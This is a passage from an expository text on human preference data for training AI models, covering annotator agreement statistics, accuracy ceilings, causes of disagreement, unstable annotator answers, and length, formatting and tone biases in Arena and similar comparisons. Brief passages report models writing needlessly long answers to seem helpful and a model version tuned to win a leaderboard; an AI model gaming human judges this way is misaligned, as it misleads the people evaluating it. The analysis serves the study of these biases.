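Many newer datasets let annotators say how much better one response is, and their developers report a weighted κ. In the usual version, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between the two answers, so answers four points apart count sixteen times as much as answers one point apart. NVIDIA uses this measure for its HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted κ of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports only 0.389 for the earlier HelpSteer2, and 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs.

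Much of this gap probably comes from which annotations were included in each calculation. Three to five people judged each HelpSteer3 pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most, dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart, and then calculated κ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used every annotation, including those on pairs left out of the HelpSteer2 release because annotators disagreed too much.

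This kind of filter can produce high agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three will choose the same one, so the three who agree most will always agree completely. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale and with fewer than five annotators, but the 0.89 still measures agreement only among the annotations that were kept, and two annotators picked at random would agree less. In the two previous datasets, agreement rose as the developers cleaned the data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness scores was 0.465 at first and 0.706 after the data vendor had reviewed each annotation at least twice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), it was 0.843 after a filter like HelpSteer3's, and 0.878 once the developers had also dropped pairs that came out as ties. Some of what they removed was surely error. Wang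 and colleagues also attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment and the removal of annotators who performed badly.

Some papers still report raw percentages of agreement. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data with language models, people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. The models agreed with each other on more than 90%, though models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

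| Labels | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators who supplied training data, with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators who supplied none, with each other | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% |
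| *TaP*, 2025 | Annotators with each other | Nearly 80% |
| *HelpSteer2*, 2024 (helpfulness scores) | Annotators with each other, before and after review | Weighted κ 0.465, then 0.706 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024 | The three most similar annotations per pair, without ties | Weighted κ 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | The three most similar annotations per pair | Weighted κ 0.890 |
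| MultiPref (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) | All annotators with each other | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) | All annotators with each other | Weighted κ 0.389 |

The percentages and the weighted κ values do not convert into each other. If two annotators favour opposite responses by a slight margin, weighted κ falls only a little, but their binary labels conflict completely.

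Researchers also differ over which statistic to use. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's κ for two annotators, Fleiss' κ for a larger group that has judged all the same items, and Krippendorff's α for a group that has not. HelpSteer2's developers said they used Cohen's κ because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely judged the same items.

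### A ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how well any model can predict a label. Suppose the majority has the same share q of annotators on every pair. Two randomly chosen annotators agree if both are in the majority or both in the minority, so raw agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.73 gives q ≈ 0.84. A model that always chooses the majority's side will therefore match a new annotator's label 84% of the time. No model can do better without information about the annotator, because the prompt and the responses don't indicate who will dissent.

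Real pairs are not equally contested, and this lowers the ceiling on a model's accuracy. At the other extreme, everyone might agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two annotators would still agree 73% of the time (on all of the 46% and half of the remaining 54%). A model could only guess on the evenly split pairs, so its accuracy could not exceed 73% either. Raw agreement of 73% therefore puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. A reward model that predicts 75% of such labels may already be at the ceiling, or it may be up to about nine points below it.

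Having more people vote on each pair helps when most annotators favour one side, but not when they are evenly split. If 84% of annotators favour one side of every pair, a majority vote among three of them will pick that side about 93% of the time, and a vote among five about 97%. On an evenly split pair, the result is random however many people vote. To tell which case applies, a developer needs to collect several labels on each pair and check how they divide before combining them.

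### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined those divisions in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's annotators had scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

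To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to another 50 pairs from each.

| Cause | How the responses differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Each answers a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | One gives more detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
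| Format | They use paragraphs, lists or headings differently | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | They differ in style, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | They assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One holds back because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One treats the task as impossible for it | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One does what the user asked and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
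| Two kinds of refusal | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | One or both contain mistakes or broken text | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. In one unclear task, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described the server in the first person, the other printed the line at which a real server waits for a command, and the user could have wanted either.

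Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve things like verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But how often each kind of disagreement occurs depends on the prompts. The two kinds of refusal that were common in the MultiPref sample did not appear in the HelpSteer2 sample.

The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations. When they sorted the same pairs independently, their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate (κ = 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a researcher can easily cite length as the reason people disagreed, even if some annotators had missed a false claim. The "errors" category does not show whether annotators missed something, because it covers errors in the responses, which annotators may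 have overlooked or may have noticed and considered minor. The study is good evidence that most contested pairs contain something on which sensible readers could differ, but weaker evidence that this difference produced the conflicting labels.

### Noise or information

Researchers in language processing long treated disagreement as error. They assumed that each item had one correct label and that annotators disagreed because they were careless or the instructions were vague. To find that label, they took a majority vote or had annotators discuss the item until they agreed. Some took disagreement as a sign of difficulty and removed the hardest items.

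Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue against this for preference data. They separate annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from what they call human label variation, meaning disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differences between people. Such variation occurs even in tasks that look objective. In one dataset, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether this implies that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said it does, 17 said the first statement neither implies nor contradicts the second, and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on how one relates electronics to technological advances in general.

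Researchers have increasingly used such variation to make models more robust, but Xu and colleagues want to preserve it as an end in itself. They argue that a preference dataset is supposed to record what people value, so a single consensus label gives a false picture of universal agreement. They ask developers to recruit annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, and to release each annotator's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers eventually did. In support, they cite Zhang, Wang and colleagues as showing that fewer than a quarter of the contested pairs reflect pure annotation error. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the category Xu and colleagues appear to have in mind concerns faults in the responses.

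Kraus and Kroll take a middle position and argue that the way to treat disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. If annotators count how often the name Susan appears in a document, there is one right answer and disagreement is noise. Classifying images allows for some reasonable disagreement, even with clear guidelines. Identifying sexist or political language requires annotators to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is part of what researchers should measure. Even on these tasks, Kraus and Kroll expect some noise from tired or inattentive annotators and object to treating every answer as equally valid.

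They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In a study of violence on television, researchers at UCLA wrote definitions detailed enough to get high agreement between annotators. In the results, *America's Funniest Home Videos* was in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A developer could make the same mistake by instructing annotators always to prefer the response with more headings. Agreement would rise, but the labels would be a worse measure of which response people find better.

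Preference labels fall across all of Kraus and Kroll's categories. A single comparison can involve both a question with a correct answer, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and one without, such as whether a poem about a goldfish is charming. A developer therefore cannot treat all disagreement in a dataset as noise, or all of it as information. Wang and colleagues say the large disagreements they exclude from HelpSteer3 may arise because the task was too subjective or because annotators missed something important. Their rule removes both kinds of disagreement, although only the second reflects a defect in the labels.

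Combining the votes also has drawbacks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. It also notes that a method designed to respect diverse preferences can still lose them if it ends by choosing one of several acceptable answers as the target. Reward models often lose disagreement in a similar way, scoring the two answers in a contested pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which everyone agrees.

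Keeping every annotator's answer preserves more information, but a three-to-two split looks the same whether the two in the minority have different tastes or misread the response. Asking the same people again can help distinguish these cases.

### The same annotator three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own preference judgments. Its 87 participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

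An answer of "about the same" on the second visit counted as a change, so not all the changes were reversals. With only ten participants, the true rate could be much higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The comparisons were not unusually close, though, because the researchers had used a language model to choose, for each participant, the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the stored facts made the most substantial difference.

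If people are this changeable more generally, disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret. Suppose two annotators have identical tastes, but each repeats only 68% of their own choices. They will also agree with each other only 68% of the time, and a researcher comparing their labels might conclude that their tastes differ. We can't tell from the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators alone whether they have somewhat different tastes and choose consistently, or have similar tastes and choose inconsistently.

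In response to the retest, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements. The model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, close to the 73.9% of such choices that the participants themselves repeated. By the earlier calculation, the highest accuracy a model could reach would be between 74% and 85%.

### Answers that are not preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply survey research on such unstable answers to preference labels in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). They represent an annotator's view of a pair of responses as a preference for one, a preference for the other, or no preference.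 One can't tell from a single answer whether the annotator had a preference. They distinguish four types of answer.

A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers to be cooperative or to complete the task. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on the dataset's 1–100 scale. Another participant scored the same accurate explanation of a rule in geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, at 89 and 15.

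A **constructed preference** is one that the annotator forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. A PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the model declined to take a strong position. The participant scored this answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Psychologists have shown that wording can also change people's preferences. For instance, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate.

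A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the task. In one PRISM case, the model repeated the user's question, and the same participant scored this response 47 once and 1 another time. The participant had presumably not read the response properly before giving it 47. The category also includes cases where annotators understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem.

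A **genuine preference** stays reasonably stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and it fits the person's related views and behaviour. It can still vary if the person has not made up their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues classify one participant's scores of 63 and 85 for a response about political insurrection as a genuine preference.

They argue that developers should sort answers in this way before deciding how to combine them. Non-attitudes carry no information about values, so developers should exclude them or give them less weight. For constructed preferences, developers should write better questions, and for artifacts, they should design a better task. Only genuine preferences justify methods for representing different people's values. This changes the dispute over whether disagreement is noise or information, because some of the annotators who disagree may have had no view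 to begin with.

### Testing the evidence

To estimate how often each type occurs, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artifacts (9%) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

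These percentages cover only cases in which people contradicted themselves. The study left out consistent scores, such as a greeting that a participant scored at 80 twice, so the 57% doesn't measure how many preference labels are non-attitudes. The study also has no reliable overall rate of contradiction. In the main analysis, 136 of about 683 pairs of similar items, or about a fifth, had scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs did. The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which participants had good reason to score differently.

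The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They could not observe what annotators were thinking, so they asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that no one could have one about a greeting, and classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it follows largely from how they defined the categories. The greeting's scores might also have depended on the other answers shown. PRISM participants scored opening answers alongside those of up to three other models, so the same greeting might have scored lower next to a friendlier one, although a score of 10 for a polite offer of help is still hard to explain that way.

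The second part of the study uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used embedding similarity to find seven pairs of related prompts, then judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests in different words. For these three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

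With only three pairs, the result depends heavily on whether they really are equivalent, and a single researcher made that decision.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average harm ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

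On average, annotators rated the first reactor prompt almost 15 points more harmful than the second. They may have reacted to its more alarming wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and trying to maximise power. The average ratings for the two app prompts are almost identical, so the large individual differences there are better evidence of instability. But one app prompt specifies that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, and the other asks for detailed steps. Some annotators could reasonably consider the one asking for detailed steps more dangerous and others not, and their differences would cancel out in the average.

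A follow-up survey with 15 participants and two prompt pairs found a statistically significant effect of wording on one pair, but the survey is too small to settle the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the combined labels. They compared how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among random sets of prompts that person had rated. Most people's ratings varied less within a theme than at random. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that unstable answers make the combined labels too permissive.

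But this measure compares ratings of different prompts, which ought to vary. An annotator who gives 100 to everything about self-harm will show no variation, while one who distinguishes a request for help from a request for instructions will show a lot. The measure could therefore favour strict annotators over careful ones. Changing the panel can also change the majority label by itself. In simulated panels of five, the label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

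Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain all of these contradictions. PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and those who remained rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. They reason that inattention would have affected those ratings too, not only the ratings of reworded prompts. They also point to PRISM, where contradictions about greetings were classified as non-attitudes and contradictions about values mostly as constructed preferences. The PRISM argument is weak because the researchers' own classification produced the pattern.

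The PluriHarms argument is stronger. If annotators were just moving the slider carelessly from time to time, large differences should be about as common for the Goldman Sachs prompts as for the others, but they were four or five times rarer. Something about the reactor and app prompts made people's ratings less stable. Annotators may have lacked a settled opinion on them, but they could also have misread them, even after passing every attention check, because these prompts are technical and harder to understand than a question about where an executive went to college.

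## Features that win comparisons

Annotators who disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, can still favor the same features on average. If people choose the answer with bullet points 60% of the time, no one could detect the preference from a single label, but it is clear across ten thousand, and a reward model will learn it. The effect of any one feature is hard to isolate because two responses to a prompt usually differ in many ways.

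Researchers have often picked a feature on a hunch, such as length or politeness, and measured whether text with that feature wins comparisons. Movva and colleagues instead extract the features from the data, so they can find preferences that nobody thought to look for. They applied their method to seven datasets: Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's first large collection of chatbot comparisons), PKU-SafeRLHF (which contains many harmful requests), the mixture of preference data used for Tülu 3, and a Reddit dataset. The Reddit dataset pairs two people's comments on the same post and counts one as the winner if it has at least twice as many upvotes.

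### From a pair of responses to a named feature

The first steps need no labels. The sparse autoencoder introduced earlier represents the difference between the two responses' embeddings with a few active features out of 32. Each active feature is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

For each feature, a language model wrote five candidate descriptions, each based on a different set of five pairs in which the feature was strong. A smaller model then marked which response in each of 300 new pairs better fitted each description, and the researchers kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's values. They dropped the feature if even the best correlation could have been due to chance. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features.

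Only then do the labels come in. For each surviving feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The regression estimates α, β and γ from the labels, with z and ℓ scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose α is zero, β is 0.4 and the responses are equally long. If the feature favours A by one standard deviation, A wins about 60% of the time. The regression includes length because headings, examples and caveats all make a response longer. Without the length term, a feature could look popular merely because people like long answers.

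Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is response A's chance of winning when it has more of the feature minus its chance when response B has more, with length held equal. Because they shuffled which response counted as A, an effect of +19 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time, not 69%. At −31 points, it wins about 34% of the time.

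Each regression includes only one feature plus length, so the effects can't be added together. For example, two of the features in Community Alignment are giving practical suggestions and offering cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details, and a single pair may well count towards both.

### How much the features explain

If the features matter, they should predict which response wins. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which response A won than to one in which response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672, while a reward model that Movva and colleagues fine-tuned on the same labels reached 0.766. The features' improvement over guessing was about two thirds of the reward model's.

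The results behind that average vary widely between datasets. On Arena, the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of describable features accounts for nearly everything the reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF, the features reached 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the list misses most of what a reward model can learn from those labels. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of what is missing may be whether an answer is correct for its prompt.

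They also checked the features against the reasons Community Alignment's annotators wrote for their choices. The match rates given earlier (60.4% for active features, 33.3% for random inactive ones) ignore direction, because the model that judged the matches was told to ignore it. If an annotator praised a response for mentioning sustainability, that would count as a match for the sustainability feature, even though responses with that feature usually lose. The match rate is evidence that people notice the features, but it doesn't test whether the regression has the sign right.

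The feature descriptions also deserve some caution, because the average correlation between a description and the feature it describes was only 0.33 across all 32 features, including the discarded ones. In the Reddit data, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote has an effect of +29 points, while one described as a detailed response of several sentences with explanations has an effect of −10. The two features presumably pick out different kinds of comment, but the descriptions don't make the difference clear. Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying pairs before drawing conclusions.

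Even a good description of a feature doesn't show that the feature caused people's choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that she wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, but the choice itself doesn't rule out that she picked Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. Movva and colleagues accept that their effects are correlations, and they rightly add that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause anyone's choice. The effects are therefore better evidence of what a reward model could learn than of what people want.

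### What wins in each dataset

Two preferences turn up across the datasets. People favour direct, relevant answers, and they favour structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most of the others are specific to one dataset. A selection:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Hedges with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 | 22% |
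| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
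| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

PRISM's participants rated a model lower both for taking a firm side and for declining to discuss the topic. They seem to have wanted a chatbot that would discuss abortion or religion and present more than one view.

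Arena voters strongly disfavoured refusals, many of which were appropriate. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found one model correctly refusing a toxic request while the other complied, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Voters also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual descriptions (−14 points). To test whether this reflected the same dislike of refusals, the researchers removed every pair in which either model explicitly refused, and the effect did not change.

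The sustainability result is easier to misread. Responses that promoted sustainability seem to have lost because they raised it where it wasn't relevant. A user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing response said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. A beginner wanted help building a website, and the losing response began with web hosts that run on renewable energy. Community Alignment's developers had asked a model for responses with diverse values, and the model added those values even to answers that didn't call for them. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves at the centre or on the left politically. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalise irrelevant digressions, or it might learn to penalise sustainability itself and mark down a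 good answer to someone who asks how to insulate a house.

These shared preferences still vary between annotators. Movva and colleagues let β vary across Community Alignment annotators, assuming its values follow a bell curve. For prose instead of lists, the curve has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. The 18% of annotators who they estimate prefer paragraphs will still get lists from a model trained on the pooled labels.

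### Datasets that contradict each other

The method learns a separate set of features for each dataset, so its results are hard to compare directly across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 widely applicable features. For 10,000 pairs of responses from each dataset, they had a language model mark which response showed more of each feature.

Several preferences reverse from one dataset to another. A flippant joke helps a response on Reddit and Arena but hurts it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favour an informal, expressive tone, while the largest effect in PRISM is a dislike of that tone. Reddit's users reward a critical stance that stresses harms, but Community Alignment's annotators prefer answers without it. On harmful requests, the kind of response that tends to win on Arena tends to lose in HH-RLHF.

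These contradictions could arise even if the datasets drew on people with similar values, because the datasets differ in their prompts, the responses on offer, and people's reasons for judging those responses. The same person can upvote a joke in a comment thread and find it irritating in reply to a question about her religion.

Developers commonly pool several preference datasets to train one model, which obscures why responses won in each dataset. Suppose jokes raise a response's odds of winning in one dataset by as much as they lower them in another of equal size. A reward model that doesn't distinguish between the two datasets will end up roughly indifferent to jokes, which suits neither group of annotators. If one dataset is three times larger, its annotators' taste will mostly prevail, so the number of pairs included from each source affects the model's tone.

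A reward model takes the prompt as input, so in principle it can learn that jokes suit some prompts and not others. This seems fairly likely to work for jokes, since a Reddit post looks quite different from a chatbot request. It is less likely to work for refusals, because requests for harmful help appear in both Arena and HH-RLHF. If two such requests are worded alike but have opposite winners, the model has no way to determine from the text which verdict to follow. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or change a model in unexpected ways, though they did not train on mixtures to measure how often either happens.

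### Length and formatting

Developers have worried about length for longer than they have about most other features. Singhal and colleagues examined it in 2023, and later researchers cite their paper when discussing policies that write unnecessarily long responses to seem more helpful or thorough. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also examined bold text, lists, exclamation marks, emojis, links and an affirmative tone. In about 50,000 human comparisons from Arena, winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and 18.5% of winners contained an exclamation mark, against 15.8% of losers. The length gap was wider when GPT-4 judged responses collected for the AlpacaEval benchmark, where winners averaged 325 words and losers 239. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

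Averages like these mix the appeal of length with everything that goes along with it. Strong models might write longer answers and also better ones. The team behind Arena tried to separate the two in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression that scores the strength of each model instead of the quality of each response. LMSYS added terms for style:

Pr(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·d)

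Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d holds the differences in style between their answers, and γ holds the weight of each difference. For length, LMSYS divided (length of A − length of B) by (length of A + length of B), so 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but for almost nothing when they are 500 and 520. They did the same for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, then normalised all four measures to make the weights comparable.

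LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If it normalised these features by dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. The same advantage in lists would win less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list weight then included some of the effect of length.

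The adjustment rearranged the leaderboard of August 2024:

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting looks far less important in LMSYS's analysis than in Movva and colleagues', where it was worth 19 points on Arena even at equal length. The votes come from different periods, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with a correct answer. They also recorded only which response had more formatting, whereas LMSYS measured the relative difference and gave lists, headers and bold text separate weights. It probably also matters that LMSYS's regression has a term for each model's strength and Movva and colleagues' does not. If the best models in 2025 used the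 most headings, Movva and colleagues' estimate for formatting would include some of the effect of those models' other merits. The true effect of formatting on Arena's voters may therefore be smaller than 19 points.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives more recent figures from a separate platform, a chat application that occasionally shows users a second model's reply beside that of the model they are already using. A response won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. A gap of 2,000 tokens is more than a thousand words, so many of these pairs presumably compared a brief reply with a much fuller one. When Scale AI added style terms like LMSYS's to its regression, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3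 from ninth to fifth. The API version of o3 often left out Markdown, the code that produces headings and bold text, and users had been rating it lower for that.

Tone also affects which response wins. When Arena had a language model classify how each chatbot sounded, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative responses beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does. Adjusting the ranking for tone, emojis and formatting lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the plainer Claude 3.7. Arena described that version of Llama 4 as a model customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025).

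Some influences on the vote lie outside the text. Scale AI's users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load, even after the adjustment for length. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, which fits Lambert's guess about fast replies, but it says that something it did not measure could be responsible. In 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that people voting in the middle of an ordinary chat favoured the response on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now includes a term for each of these biases in its regression. It also appears to have made the style adjustment standard, since an independent tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, lists the adjusted ranking as the site's default view.

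### When length or structure is a merit

People can have good reasons to prefer long or well-organised answers. One Community Alignment annotator chose a bicycle tour itinerary because the list made the route easier to read and understand. Another picked the most structured response because the user had asked for a plot outline. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, length accounted for about a third of the advantage of training on labels, but a longer summary has room for more of what matters in the post.

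LMSYS acknowledges that its adjustment can remove this kind of merit. On a reasoning question, a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. The regression then attributes some of the improvement to length and lowers the score of any model that answers this way. An adjusted ranking is useful for comparing models as if they wrote at the same length, but users see answers at their actual lengths, so a model with a lower adjusted rank isn't necessarily worse to use. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

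A cleaner test keeps the words fixed and changes only the presentation. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed a given feature from responses that contained it and asked which version a judge preferred, using 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8%, counting ties as half a win. One reward model trained on a large pool of preference data chose bold text 95.5% of the time. The researchers treat anything far from 50% as bias. That standard would be too strict for human readers, because bold type can help them find the answer in a long page. It is more reasonable for a model, which gains nothing from being able to skim. Only models judged these pairs, so we still don't know how often people would choose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer.

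A judge's instructions may also affect how much it relies on appearance. In UltraFeedback, another dataset labelled by GPT-4, the model scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores were then averaged. The winning responses were 13% longer than the losing ones, compared with 36% in the AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues think that scoring the qualities separately reduced the influence of format. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

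Length is most clearly a shortcut when judges prefer a longer answer to a more accurate one. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results can't show how often this happens. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested it more directly by having crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges sometimes rated an answer with factual errors above one that was too short or had grammatical errors.

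## Errors that annotators do not notice

An annotator who prefers a long, inaccurate answer to a short, accurate one may care more about detail than accuracy or may have missed the mistake, and the label is the same in both cases. Annotators can mark a response down only for faults they detect in the time they have, so a false statement that they believe does not count against the response.

Suppose one response in a pair contains a factual error but is otherwise more appealing. A share d of annotators notice the error and choose the other response. The rest miss it and choose the inaccurate response with probability p. The accurate response then wins with probability

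Pr(accurate response wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − p)

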